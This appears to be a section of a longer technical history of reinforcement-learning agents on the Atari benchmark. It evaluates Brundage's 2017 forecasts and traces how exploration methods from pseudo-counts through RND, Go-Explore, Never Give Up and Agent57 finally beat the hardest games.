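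That leaves UNREAL, which is a poor basis for calling the forecast correct. Jaderberg and colleagues tried 50 random settings on every game and reported the average of the three best runs. In a 2018 review, Brundage counted only medians from systems that used the same settings for all games, and therefore excluded UNREAL when judging the 2017 forecasts. The review gives the best score of 2016 as about 150%, or about 250% with tuning for each game. The forecast was also for no-op starts, but Horgan and colleagues list UNREAL's 250% under human starts and give 331% for no-op starts.

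The forecast was too high if the settings had to be the same for every game, and too low if they could vary between games. It was correct only if a tuned score from the other test condition counts. The first reading matches what Brundage later said he meant. On that reading, the best score at the end of 2016 was 172%, from the duelling network with prioritised replay. Wang and colleagues had probably published that score before he made the forecast, in which case a forecast of no progress for the rest of 2016 would have been exactly right.

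Still, 172% is only 18 points below the range, and Brundage called the forecast a "sidenote". The result gives little support to the idea that the median was following a predictable line.

### The forecasts for 2017

The January 2017 post made four forecasts about the suite as a whole, this time with probabilities:

- The best median at the end of 2017 would be between 300% and 500% (80%).
- It would be between 400% and 500% (60%).
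- The best mean would be between 1,500% and 4,000% (60%).
- An agent would match A3C's score using 5% as much data (70%).

Brundage again extended the trends by eye. He favoured the upper half of his range for the median because he thought median scores might be growing exponentially. He based this partly on UNREAL's 250%, a score that his own rules would later exclude. The latest mean score was PGQL's 877%. The exponential curve he had drawn in April had turned out too shallow, and he gave a wide range for the mean because he was unsure how fast it was growing.

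Brundage resolved all four as true after consulting Marc Bellemare, a co-creator of the Arcade Learning Environment. Both forecasts about the median were true because of Ape-X's score of 434%. Without it, the best score would have been Rainbow's 223%, and both would have failed. For the mean, he pointed to published scores above 1,500% from agents trained on 300 million frames per game.

The fourth forecast was harder to settle because nobody was sure how much data A3C had used. *Combining policy gradient and Q-learning* gives 200 million frames. Bellemare first assumed 320 million, then worked out from other papers that it was closer to a billion. Five per cent could therefore mean 10, 16 or 50 million frames. Brundage read Rainbow's learning curve by eye and concluded that it had passed A3C's score within 10 million frames. Bellemare thought Rainbow would just miss the target if A3C had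 used 320 million frames, but agreed that the forecast had come true if the figure was a billion.

### Was it progress or just more computing?

Bellemare accepted that Ape-X had the best scores but doubted that they showed much about AI technology. Comparing it with agents that had used far less computing power, he wrote, was "more measuring the availability of resources to AI researchers". He would have resolved the median and mean forecasts as false if only results with similar computing power counted. Brundage agreed that ignoring the difference in computing power could make readers overestimate progress. He left the forecasts as true because he had set no limit on computing power when he made them.

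The objection is strong for the median. Every step from DQN to the duelling network with prioritised replay had used one GPU and 200 million frames, so the early trend came from better algorithms. With the same GPU and frame limits, the median rose by 51 points in the year and a half before Rainbow, whereas a straight-line extrapolation would have added about 120. The kind of progress that Brundage had extrapolated had slowed, and a different kind brought the score back into his forecast range. The objection is weaker for the mean, because 300 million frames is only one and a half times the usual amount.

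Hardware alone does not explain Ape-X's result. In 2015 DeepMind's Gorila spread DQN over more than 100 machines, but its no-op median over 49 games was only 96%. Ape-X could make use of so much play partly because it had a good way of choosing what to learn from, prioritised replay, which did not exist when Gorila came out. Whether Ape-X's extra hardware matters also depends on what the forecast is for. Someone predicting how well the best agent will play next year should count Ape-X in full, while someone estimating how fast algorithms are improving should compare Rainbow with its predecessors.

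By AI Impacts' measure, Ape-X was not a large discontinuity. Between DQN and Rainbow the no-op median rose by about 54 points a year, so Ape-X's extra 211 points amount to nearly four years of progress at once, or about a year and a half on an exponential trend. Both are well below the ten years that AI Impacts calls substantial. Even so, a forecast for the following December that missed by four years of progress would have been badly wrong.

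### The Brier score

Brundage's overall Brier score for 2017 was 0.22, slightly better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. The Atari forecasts did much better than the rest, but only on the more generous way of resolving them:

| Forecast for the end of 2017 | Probability | Squared error, as resolved | Squared error, at similar computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 300–500% | 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
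| Median of 400–500% | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Mean of 1,500–4,000% | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| A3C's score with 5% of the data | 70% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Average | | 0.11 | 0.36 |

The other eight terms in his calculation average 0.28, which is worse than guessing. They cover topics such as speech recognition, transfer learning (applying what was learned on one task to another), and single games such as Go, StarCraft and Montezuma's Revenge. One of the eight is a prediction that two particular techniques would contribute to an impressive result in transfer learning. Brundage wrote that he would not count it because no such result had appeared, but his formula includes it. Without it, the other seven average 0.27 and the overall score improves to 0.21.

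Brundage concluded that he had done better when he extrapolated numbers than when he relied on a few optimistic experts or on how fashionable a research area was. The gap between 0.11 and 0.28 fits that conclusion but is weak evidence for it. The two forecasts about the median overlap, since any score between 400% and 500% makes both true, and a single agent's result decided both. Together they amount to one forecast, with a 60% probability for 400–500%, 20% for 300–400% and 20% for anything else. Dropping either one leaves an average between 0.10 and 0.14 for the remaining three, so the overlap hardly changes the score, but there are fewer independent successes than the list suggests.

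The ruling on computing power matters far more. If only results that used similar computing power count, the Atari forecasts average 0.36 and the overall score goes from 0.21 to 0.30, which is worse than forecasting 50% every time. Whether trend extrapolation succeeded here therefore depends mostly on whether Ape-X counts.

### Why the median is smoother than the games

The median is steady partly because a gain on a single game can raise it no further than the next score up. If the three middle scores out of 57 are 140%, 146% and 151%, the median is 146%. An agent that goes from 0% to 5,000% on one game raises the median only to 151%. To double the median, an agent has to improve on many middling games at once.

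The games have enough in common that scores on a few of them can predict the median score across the full set. Aitchison and colleagues could estimate the median to within about 10% from Battle Zone, Double Dunk, Name This Game, Phoenix and Q*bert. Their estimate was 475% for Ape-X, whose actual median was 434%, and 225% for Rainbow, whose actual median was 227%. Name This Game alone predicts the median to within about 27%, which is more accurate than the seven games in the first DQN paper combined. Scores on the five games also closely predict scores on 17 of the individual games.

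This suggests that most of the games reward the same general skill of learning accurate values from frequent rewards. A change that improves that skill, such as prioritised replay, therefore raises scores on dozens of games together. However, the finding comes from comparing algorithms, not from tracking scores over time, so it shows that scores on most games tend to rise together but not that they rise at a steady rate. The best median score barely moved in 2016, then nearly doubled within months in late 2017.

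Single games were far more erratic. From human starts, the duelling network scored 15,840 on Asterix and C51 scored about 396,000, although their medians were only eight points apart. Rainbow, with a higher median than either, scored about 280,000. *Observe and Look Further* (2018) lists scores for Rainbow and Ape-X in the same condition:

| Game | Rainbow | Ape-X | Human average |
|---|---|---|---|
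| Asterix | 280,114 | 283,180 | 7,536 |
| Asteroids | 2,249 | 117,303 | 36,517 |
| Bowling | 39.4 | 30.2 | 146.5 |
| Chopper Command | 10,916 | 576,602 | 8,930 |

The median score rose from 153% to 358% between these two agents. A forecaster who knew that in advance could not have predicted from it that scores would rise fiftyfold on Asteroids, hardly change on Asterix and fall on Bowling.

Some games barely follow the common pattern. In Skiing, which gives the whole score at the end of the run, agents that are better at Alien or Ms. Pac-Man tend to do worse. The median could also pass 400% while scores on the hard-exploration games stayed near zero. Brundage had given a 70% chance of superhuman play at Montezuma's Revenge, but this did not happen in the year that his forecasts for the median came true.

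## 2013 to 2017: the games on which agents kept failing

While the best median score climbed past 400%, agents stayed close to random play on a few games. Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall!, Private Eye and Venture give almost no points until the player makes a long series of correct moves. In Skiing and Solaris, a move can affect the score much later. Frostbite gives points early, but a high score requires finishing a task with many steps.

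The DQN and A3C scores below were measured after 200 million frames per game and are from *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016). The random and human scores are from *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020), which used somewhat different test conditions.

| Game | Main difficulty | Random | DQN | A3C | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
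| Montezuma's Revenge | Rare rewards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall! | Rare rewards, frequent penalties | −229 | −84 | −9 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | Rare rewards | 25 | 70 | 95 | 69,571 |
| Venture | Rare rewards | 0 | 55 | 0 | 1,188 |
| Skiing | Delayed result | −17,098 | −26,402 | −23,670 | −4,337 |
| Solaris | Delayed result | 1,236 | 806 | 2,157 | 12,327 |
| Frostbite | Task with many steps | 65 | 707 | 290 | 4,335 |

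### The first room of Montezuma's Revenge

Each level of Montezuma's Revenge has 24 rooms, and the first points come from a key in the starting room. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists the moves needed to reach the key. The player climbs down a ladder, jumps to a rope and then to a platform, and climbs down a second ladder. The player then walks left, jumps over a skull and climbs another ladder to the key. To leave the room, the player has to go all the way back and open one of two doors.

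In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent earns nothing until it gets the key. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, write the chance of getting the key as the product of the chances of completing five stages. If each stage had a one-in-ten chance (an invented figure), random play would complete all five about once in 100,000 tries. They report that random play in the real game earns a reward about once in half a million steps.

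Random play rarely reaches a reward in Montezuma's Revenge, but DQN makes 50 million decisions in a full training run. If a step is one decision, random play of that length would reach a reward about 100 times. Machado and colleagues found that DQN occasionally scores in the game but never learns to do so consistently. Its replay memory is probably part of the reason, because the network trains on a rare reward only about eight times before the program discards it. Each of those updates carries value back by one decision, and the key is many decisions from the start.

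A person would not play the game at random, because someone who sees a key, a ladder and a skull has a fair idea of what to do with each. *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (2016) similarly observes that what human players try depends on what they see. It also reports that every deep reinforcement learning method had until then failed to learn a successful policy for the game.

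### Why more play helps so little

Salimans and Chen illustrate the problem with a toy corridor of N squares. On each square, one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. The only reward is at the far end, and nothing on one square helps the agent guess the right action on the next.

A random agent gets all N actions right with probability (1/2)^N, so on average it needs 2^N attempts. Most attempts end after a move or two, and the average number of actions before the first reward works out at 2^(N+1) − 2:

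| Squares | Average attempts | Average actions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 2,046 |
| 20 | 1 million | 2.1 million |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 2.1 billion |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 2.2 trillion |

DQN's 50 million decisions are enough, on average, to cross a corridor of 24 squares. Ape-X played 114 times as much, which would extend the corridor by seven squares, to 31. If the agent had to find the one correct action out of 18 on each square, DQN's training would be enough for six squares and Ape-X's for seven.

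Real games are more forgiving than the corridor, because many different sequences of moves lead to the key and a wrong move often does no harm. But in a corridor with two actions to choose from, doubling the amount of play lets the agent reach only one more square. This shows why extra computing power, which raised the median so much in 2017, could make almost no difference in a game like this.

A long corridor is a much smaller problem once the agent has found the reward. Salimans and Chen also started their agent one square from the end and moved the starting point back each time it had learned the rest. The number of steps then grows roughly with N², which is 900 for 30 squares instead of two billion. They did the same in Montezuma's Revenge, starting the agent near the end of a recorded human game and gradually moving the starting point back to the beginning. The agent eventually scored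 74,500. So a network could learn the moves well enough if something else found the rewards.

### Games that punish exploration

In Pitfall!, agents can also lose points. Machado and colleagues note that random exploration there is more likely to lose points than to gain them, so simple agents learn to stay put. *Memory Based Trajectory-conditioned Policies for Learning from Sparse Rewards* (2019) adds that positive rewards are much rarer than in Montezuma's Revenge. An agent that neither gains nor loses points scores zero, which is 229 points better than random play, so doing nothing is the best policy known to an agent that has never found any treasure. A3C scored −9, close to the score for doing nothing.

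Tennis has the same trap, but it is harder to see in the human-normalised score. Random play loses by about 24 points and the professional tester lost by 8.3, so an agent that scores zero by avoiding play gets a human-normalised score of 154%. Several of the 2012 learners finished within 0.2 points of zero, which is well above human level by the usual measure, even though they were hardly playing.

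### Skiing, Solaris and Frostbite

In Skiing, the player has to get downhill through a series of gates as fast as possible. According to Badia and colleagues, each missed gate adds a five-second penalty, and the reward, a negative number proportional to the total time, comes only at the end of the run. The agent has to work out which of several hundred earlier moves made the result good or bad. Exploration is not the main problem, because an agent playing at random easily reaches the end.

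DQN's settings made this nearly impossible. The agent makes about 600 decisions in a 40-second run, and with a discount factor of 0.99, the final result counts for only about 0.2% of its full value at the first decision. DQN also clips every penalty to −1, so the penalty at the finish is the same whether the agent misses one gate or all of them. Because discounting makes later penalties count for less, an agent trained this way even has an incentive to delay finishing. That may be why DQN and A3C both did worse than random play.

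The discount factor seems to matter a great deal. One of Badia and colleagues' agents used 0.9999, at which a result 600 decisions away keeps about 94% of its weight, and it scored about −4,600, close to the tester's −4,337. The tester was also unusually hard to beat on this game, because the best possible score, −3,272, is only 108% of human level and passing 100% takes a nearly perfect run.

Solaris is harder to classify. The 2016 paper on count-based exploration lists it among the games with sparse rewards, while Badia and colleagues group it with Skiing as a credit assignment problem. Random play earns about a tenth of the tester's score, so rewards are easier to find than in Venture. This suggests exploration is at most part of the difficulty.

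In Frostbite, the player scores by jumping between moving ice floes. The jumps also build an igloo, which the player must complete and enter to reach the next level. An agent can therefore collect points steadily without discovering what the igloo is for. A person would treat building the igloo as a subgoal, but DQN can represent a subgoal only through its estimates of future points. Even so, the linear learner Blob-PROST averaged 3,390, so methods without explicit subgoals could earn most of the tester's score.

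### Rewarding agents for reaching new situations

If the game gives no points, the agent can instead get an intrinsic reward, a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. In small problems, the program can simply count how many times the agent has visited each situation x and add a bonus proportional to 1/√N(x), where N(x) is the count. The bonus shrinks as a situation becomes familiar, so the agent moves on to less familiar ones.

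Counting fails in Atari because the agent rarely sees exactly the same screen twice. Nearly every count would be zero, even for a screen that differs from a familiar one by only a few pixels. In 2016 Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with a pseudo-count, an estimate derived from a density model, which is a program that assigns a probability to each screen based on the screens that came before. Their model shrank the screen to 42 by 42 pixels in eight shades of grey and predicted each pixel from its neighbours above and to the left.

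Suppose that the model gives a screen probability ρ, and that after training on that screen once more it gives probability ρ′. If the model were counting, these would be ρ = N/n and ρ′ = (N + 1)/(n + 1), where n is the total number of screens. Solving the two equations for N gives the pseudo-count:

N = ρ(1 − ρ′) ÷ (ρ′ − ρ)

If one more viewing of a screen raises the probability the model assigns to it from 0.01 to 0.010989, the pseudo-count is about 10, so the screen is fairly familiar. If the probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.0051, the pseudo-count is about 0.02. The model learned a lot from that one viewing, so the screen must be new to it.

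The agent then receives a bonus of 0.05 ÷ √(N + 0.01) on top of the game's own reward, where N is the screen's pseudo-count. The bonus is 0.5 for a completely new screen, about 0.016 for a screen with a pseudo-count of 10, and 0.005 for one with a pseudo-count of 100. For comparison, any gain in points counts as a reward of 1 after clipping.

Bellemare and colleagues first checked the pseudo-count on Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The pseudo-count for the far side was almost zero when the chicken first reached it, and it stayed well below the one for the starting position, which the chicken visited about 100 times as often. Exact counts would have been useless because the cars were in different places each time.

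They then added the bonus to a version of Double DQN. After 50 million frames of Montezuma's Revenge, the agent with the bonus had visited 15 rooms and the one without it had visited two. The agent with the bonus averaged 2,461 points at that stage and 3,439 after 100 million frames. Earlier agents had mostly scored close to zero. One of the five runs consistently reached 6,600.

The bonus was only partly responsible, because Bellemare and colleagues also mixed DQN's usual target with the Monte Carlo return, the discounted sum of the rewards the agent went on to receive in that episode. This lets a distant reward change the estimated value of an early move in one update instead of hundreds. Without it, the agent still explored more widely than before, but its value estimates and score soon deteriorated. Ostrovski, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density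 Models*, were surprised by how much the mixed target helped in the games with the rarest rewards.

The method was also fragile. With the same kind of bonus, A3C averaged 1,127 on Montezuma's Revenge when losing a life did not end the training episode, and 143 when it did. In the second set-up, A3C still scored zero on Venture with the bonus, and its score on Pitfall! dropped from −9 to −156, presumably because an agent that explores more runs into more hazards. Ostrovski and colleagues replaced the density model with a neural network and got the best results to date on Private Eye and Venture. But Machado and colleagues wrote later in 2017 that no exploration method had made meaningful progress on Pitfall!, where only agents that learned from human demonstrations had succeeded.

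### The forecast for Montezuma's Revenge

In January 2017, Brundage gave a 70% chance that an agent would score above 120% of the human tester's score on Montezuma's Revenge by the end of the year. He correctly noted that scores were already near DeepMind's threshold for human-level play, 75% of the tester's score. The best average was 3,439 points, which is 79% of the 4,366.7 that DeepMind first published for the tester. On that scale, 120% is 5,240 points, so the best average had to rise by about half.

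It rose much less. Salimans and Chen list a score of 3,705.5 for the neural-network version of the bonus, an increase of 8%. The highest 2017 score they list is 4,739.6, or 109%, from a version of DQN that also learned from human demonstrations. Marc Bellemare told Brundage that every Atari measure in the forecasts had improved significantly in 2017 except perhaps this one.

Brundage resolved the forecast as false, which gave it a squared error of 0.49. He had not specified whether he meant an average or a best-case result, and after making the forecast he noticed that a single run in 2016 had already scored well over 120%. If one run were enough, the forecast would have been true before he made it, and his overall Brier score would improve from 0.22 to 0.19. His stricter reading seems right, because a forecast about what algorithms can achieve should not depend on one lucky run.

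He blamed the error on deferring to a few experts who were optimistic about AI progress. He spent much of his time with people who worried about AI's effects on society, some of whom worried because they expected fast progress, and he resolved to seek out more sceptics. His explanation is plausible, but there was another reason for caution. The 2016 result came from a new method that raised the best average score from near zero to 3,439 in one step, so there was no trend to extrapolate. To score more, an agent had to repeat everything it had already learned and then find the next reward, which could be many moves away.

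He may have been only about a year too early. *Go-Explore* (2019) reports that the best average scores for agents with intrinsic rewards were around 11,500 by January 2019, and that its own method averaged 43,763 without using knowledge of the game.

### Which games could someone have named in advance?

Researchers had identified several of these games before DQN existed. In 2012, Bellemare and colleagues tested search programs, which came first on 49 of 55 games. They wrote that four of the six exceptions (Freeway, Private Eye, Montezuma's Revenge and Venture) had sparse rewards and needed long-term planning. The better search method looked at most 300 frames, or five seconds, ahead, which was rarely enough to score a point in these games.

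The table compares the 2012 results with DQN's later scores. The "simple policies" play at random or repeat one action all or most of the time.

| Game | Best simple policy, 2012 | Best learner, 2012 | Best search, 2012 | DQN, 2016 | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 22.5 | 19.1 | 0.4 | 30.6 | 29.6 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.3 | 10.7 | 0 | 0 | 4,753 |
| Private Eye | 1,947 | 684 | 100 | 70 | 69,571 |
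| Venture | 0 | 66 | 0 | 55 | 1,188 |

Three of the four games were still unsolved in 2017. The exception was Freeway, and the table shows why a forecaster might have left it off the list. Random play scores zero because the chicken keeps changing direction, but a policy that mostly repeats one action, presumably "up", crosses the road repeatedly. No such shortcut worked in Montezuma's Revenge or Venture. In Private Eye, repeating one action earned more than any learner or search program, but less than 3% of the tester's score.

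The 2012 list could not have included Pitfall! or Solaris, which were not yet in the suite. The 2016 paper on pseudo-counts covered both and sorted the games by how hard they are to explore. Its hardest group was seven games with sparse rewards: Freeway, Gravitar, Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall!, Private Eye, Solaris and Venture. MuZero, a DeepMind program from 2019 that beat the human benchmark on 51 of the 57 games, is a good test of this list. Five of its six failures were on the list, whereas seven games picked at random would have included fewer than one of those failures on average. The list partly reflects hindsight, since DQN's results were public by 2016, but its predictions held for three more years of rapid progress.

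MuZero's sixth failure was Skiing, which the 2016 list classed as easy. That was a fair judgment about exploration, but exploration isn't the only thing that makes a game hard. The 2012 results didn't help predict the failure either, because every agent scored between −1.1 and 0, apparently under a different scoring rule. But by 2015, anyone who knew that the result came at the end of the run and that DQN used a discount factor of 0.99 could have worked out that Skiing would be a problem.

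*Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) measures this kind of difficulty by how far ahead a program would have to search, judging each position by playing on at random, before the best action stood out. In many of the 155 test environments, no search was needed, because the action that worked best when followed by random play was also the best action for a perfect player. In the others, PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, failed more often than it succeeded. These results came too late for the forecasters of 2017, but they support the idea behind the 2012 list, that how much random play reveals about good moves is a useful guide to which games will be hard for agents.

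Forecasters who knew which games were hard could not tell from that when agents would learn to play them well, or in what order. Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall! were both on the 2016 list of games with sparse rewards. By then, one new method had already raised the score on Montezuma's Revenge from near zero to 79% of the tester's, but agents could make progress on Pitfall! only with human demonstrations.

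## 2018 to 2020: how the last games were beaten

By the end of 2018, the DeepMind agent R2D2 was beating the professional tester on 52 of the 57 Atari games. The exceptions were Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall!, and Private Eye, which required better exploration, and Skiing and Solaris, which required better ways to connect a move with a much later result. In 2020, Agent57 beat the tester on all 57.

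### Learning from human players

The simplest fix for exploration is to show the agent where the rewards are. Salimans and Chen did this for Montezuma's Revenge with one recorded human game, and other teams added human moves to the experience that a DQN-style agent learns from. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards et al., 2018) lists several agents trained this way that played the game about as well as human experts, or better.

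They also note that an agent can score well just by memorising a sequence of moves, because an Atari game plays out in the same way whenever the player presses the same buttons at the same times. Researchers can prevent this with sticky actions, where the emulator sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. None of these agents had faced sticky actions. The approach also needed a person who could already play the game, so it left open whether a program could find the rewards for itself.

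### Random Network Distillation

In October 2018, OpenAI published Random Network Distillation (RND), a new kind of intrinsic reward that uses two neural networks. The first, the target, has fixed random weights and turns each screen into a list of arbitrary numbers. The second, the predictor, trains on the screens the agent visits to output the same numbers. The agent's bonus for reaching a screen is the squared difference between the two lists.

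Suppose the target outputs 0.3 and −1.2 for a new screen and the predictor outputs 0.1 and −0.9 (invented figures). The bonus is the squared error, 0.2² + 0.3² = 0.13. After training on many similar screens, the predictor might output 0.29 and −1.18, which would lower the bonus to 0.0005. The error therefore serves roughly the same purpose as a visit count, but takes much less computation than a pseudo-count.

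In some earlier methods, a network predicted the next screen, and the agent earned a bonus when the prediction was wrong. These agents can get stuck on anything random, such as television static, because the errors never go away. RND avoids this because the target's output depends only on the current screen. Burda and colleagues tested the difference by switching their agent to next-screen prediction and changing nothing else. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms, because sticky actions made it impossible to predict which room it would be in after the next step. It averaged 400 points, against 8,152 with RND.

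RND also lets future bonuses count across the end of a game. If losing the last life cut off all future bonuses, the agent would have a reason to avoid dangerous places, even when unexplored rooms lay beyond them. Burda and colleagues could not do the same for points, because an agent might then collect an easy early reward, die on purpose and repeat. The network therefore estimates future bonuses and future points separately, each with its own discount factor.

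The table gives average scores after about 2 billion frames, ten times as many as DQN was trained on. Burda and colleagues added the bonus to a learning algorithm called PPO.

| Game | PPO alone | PPO with RND | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
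| Venture | 0 | 1,859 | 1,188 |

With the bonus, the agent outscored the tester on Montezuma's Revenge and Venture. On Montezuma's Revenge, it also passed the score Brundage had forecast for the end of 2017, but ten months late. More play had helped a little, since PPO without the bonus reached about 2,500 where DQN had scored zero. It seems it could not have helped further, because according to *Go-Explore*, standard agents without an exploration bonus scored no more than 2,500 even after 22 billion frames.

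RND rarely finished the first level, which ends behind two locked doors. The level has six doors and four keys, and each key works only once, so the player has to save two keys for the end, even though using them earlier would earn points immediately. Burda and colleagues conclude that RND can handle short-term choices, such as whether to pick up an object, but not plans that span a whole level.

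### Go-Explore

*Go-Explore* traces the failures of intrinsic rewards to two problems. The first is that an agent can lose track of promising places. For example, an agent might start between two mazes, explore half of the western one and then wander into the eastern one. By the time it has used up the bonuses in the east, the route back to the unexplored half of the western maze is too familiar to earn any bonus, so the agent has no incentive to return.

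The second problem is that agents explore by making some random moves, which can knock them off course on the way to a distant place. If 1% of moves are random, an agent has only about a 5% chance of making 300 moves in a row without a random one.

Go-Explore, a method from Uber's AI laboratory, deals with both problems by keeping an archive of every distinct situation it has reached. To decide what counts as distinct, it shrinks each screen to 11 by 8 pixels in eight shades of grey and treats screens that then look identical as the same "cell". It repeats three steps:

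1. It picks a cell from the archive, favouring those that it has rarely visited or that recently led somewhere new.
2. It returns to that cell by restoring a saved state of the emulator.
3. It makes 100 mostly repetitive random moves, and saves any new cells it reaches or any better route to an old one.

This phase uses no neural network and produces lists of button presses that would fail as soon as the timing changed. A second phase therefore trains a network with Salimans and Chen's method, using the discovered routes in place of a human recording. The second phase includes sticky actions, so the network has to learn to recover when a move goes wrong. Training succeeded in 40% of attempts with one route and in all five attempts with ten.

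The resulting networks averaged 43,763 points on Montezuma's Revenge. The second phase took over 4 billion frames, compared with 1.2 billion for exploration.

### The dispute over Go-Explore

Some of Go-Explore's most striking results also relied on knowledge of the game. In one version, hand-written code read the player's position and room number from the screen, along with the level and keys in Montezuma's Revenge, and used them to define the cells. The final network still played from pixels alone. Its average score on Montezuma's Revenge rose to 666,474, and one run passed 18 million, against a human record of about 1.2 million. The agents had trained on routes through three levels, and they could play beyond those because every later level is nearly identical to the third.

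Go-Explore averaged 59,494 points on Pitfall!, but only with this knowledge. Without it, the exploration phase reached 22 rooms and found no treasure, probably because many different places in the game look almost the same.

The other objection was that restoring saved states is cheating. Most competing agents had to walk back to a distant room every time and faced randomness throughout training, whereas Go-Explore explored a version of the game without it. A robot learning in the real world can't restore a saved state. *Go-Explore* argues that most practical training happens in simulators, which can usually be reset, and that only the finished agent has to cope with randomness. It suggests separate benchmarks for the two kinds of problem.

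That reply seems reasonable, but it means Go-Explore's scores and RND's measure different abilities. Exploring without randomness can also lead to routes that are useless in practice. In one example from the paper, the program finds a lucky sequence of steps across a busy road and ignores a longer route over a bridge, the only one that would work reliably. Still, access to the emulator cannot fully explain Go-Explore's scores, because the search programs of 2012 had it too and scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge.

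Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, answered both objections, though in separate experiments. The new version adjusts how much it shrinks the screen as it explores, instead of relying on game knowledge. It still restored saved states during exploration, but with sticky actions switched on, its final networks beat the tester on all 11 games that the team considered hard or unsolved. On Pitfall! it averaged 6,954 points to the tester's 6,464. Another variant trains a network to return to earlier places by playing, so it needs no saved states and can handle randomness throughout training. However, Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022) point out in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* that shrinking the screen in this way is highly specific to Atari.

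### R2D2 and MuZero

Other DeepMind agents, which used no exploration bonus, got close to beating every game. R2D2, from 2018, kept Ape-X's many parallel copies and prioritised replay, but used a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one decision to the next. It trained on sequences of 80 consecutive decisions instead of single transitions. DQN used only the last four frames, while R2D2 could use information from many seconds earlier. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (Fan, 2021) puts R2D2's training at 10 billion frames.

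*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, which searches possible future moves before it acts. It learns its own model of the game, whereas the search programs of 2012 relied on the emulator. Its median score, 2,382%, was the highest of any agent at the time, but it beat the tester on only 51 games. The 51 included Tennis, where MuZero averaged exactly zero, a score an agent can get by avoiding play.

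MuZero scored zero, or close to it, on Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Venture. Searching ahead doesn't help when the agent has never found a reward that its model could learn to predict.

### Never Give Up

*Never Give Up* (2020) introduced an agent that combined R2D2 with an intrinsic reward based on two kinds of novelty. The first is novelty within the current episode. The agent keeps a memory of the situations it has met since the game began and empties it when the game ends. To compare situations, it uses a network trained to work out which action the agent took between one screen and the next. This makes the comparison depend mostly on things the agent can control and less on background changes. The bonus is

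episode bonus = 1 ÷ (√(total similarity to the 10 nearest situations in memory) + a small constant)

Identical situations have a similarity of 1, and very different ones have a similarity near 0. If the memory holds four near-identical situations and nothing else similar, the bonus is about 1/√4 = 0.5. This is close to the 1/√N bonus of the count-based methods, except that the count resets with every game.

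The second kind is novelty over the whole of training, which the agent measures with RND. The agent multiplies the episode bonus by the RND error, rescaled and limited to between 1 and 5. A situation worth 0.5 within the episode therefore earns up to 2.5 if the agent has hardly ever seen it before, and 0.5 if it is thoroughly familiar. With RND alone, the bonus disappears as the agent gets to know a game, but with the episode memory, crossing familiar rooms earns a bonus again in every new episode, so the agent always has an incentive to explore.

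The agent also learns 32 policies at once. Each policy j maximises a different reward:

reward for policy j = game points + βⱼ × intrinsic reward

One policy has β = 0 and is trained only to score points, while the others explore to different degrees. A single network learns all 32, with the policy's number as one of its inputs, so what it learns from exploring can also improve the policy that plays for points. The more exploratory policies use lower discount factors, which give less weight to distant rewards, because their bonuses arrive constantly.

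Never Give Up beat the tester on Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Private Eye, three of the five games on which R2D2 had failed to. But it beat the tester on 51 games in total, one fewer than R2D2, because it failed on some games that R2D2 had played well, including Surround, Ice Hockey and Robotank.

### What Agent57 changed

Badia and colleagues built Agent57 by making three changes to Never Give Up.

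The first was to estimate points and bonuses with two separate networks and add the results:

Qⱼ = Q_points + βⱼ × Q_intrinsic

In principle, one network could learn the same sum. Badia and colleagues used a toy game to show why this is difficult. An agent in a 15-by-15 room looks for a coin, and the game ends when it finds it. The best policy for points is to go straight to the coin, while the best policy for novelty is to visit every square except the coin's. When a single network had to represent both policies, the one that played for points got worse as the researchers increased the weight on novelty. With two networks, it remained reliable. Surround poses much the same conflict, because trapping the opponent earns a point but ends the round, while wandering keeps leading to new situations.

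The second change was a bandit algorithm, which chooses among options with uncertain rewards. Never Give Up had divided its play equally among the 32 policies. In Agent57, each of the 256 copies of the agent chooses a policy at the start of every episode. Half the time it chooses at random. Otherwise, the copy averages each policy's score over its own last 160 episodes, adds a small bonus for policies it has rarely tried, and picks the policy with the highest total.

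The bandit also made very high discount factors practical. The discount factors of Agent57's policies range from 0.99, at which rewards matter for roughly the next seven seconds, to 0.9999, at which they matter for about eleven minutes. Using 0.9999 for every game made R2D2 unstable, but a bandit can select it only where it helps. On Skiing, the bandit settled on the high discount factor soon after the agent began to improve. On Gravitar, it started with exploratory policies and later moved towards policies that maximize the score.

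The third and simplest change was to train Agent57 on sequences of 160 decisions instead of 80, so the network could learn to remember events from further back.

### Which change beat which game

| Game | Human | MuZero | R2D2 | Never Give Up | R2D2 with bandit | Agent57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 0 | 2,667 | 19,094 | 3,000 | 9,352 |
| Pitfall! | 6,464 | 0 | 0 | 15,334 | 0 | 18,756 |
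| Private Eye | 69,571 | 15,300 | 18,765 | 100,314 | 40,700 | 79,716 |
| Skiing | −4,337 | −29,968 | −17,798 | −24,271 | −3,851 | −4,203 |
| Solaris | 12,327 | 57 | 11,248 | 7,254 | 67,306 | 44,200 |
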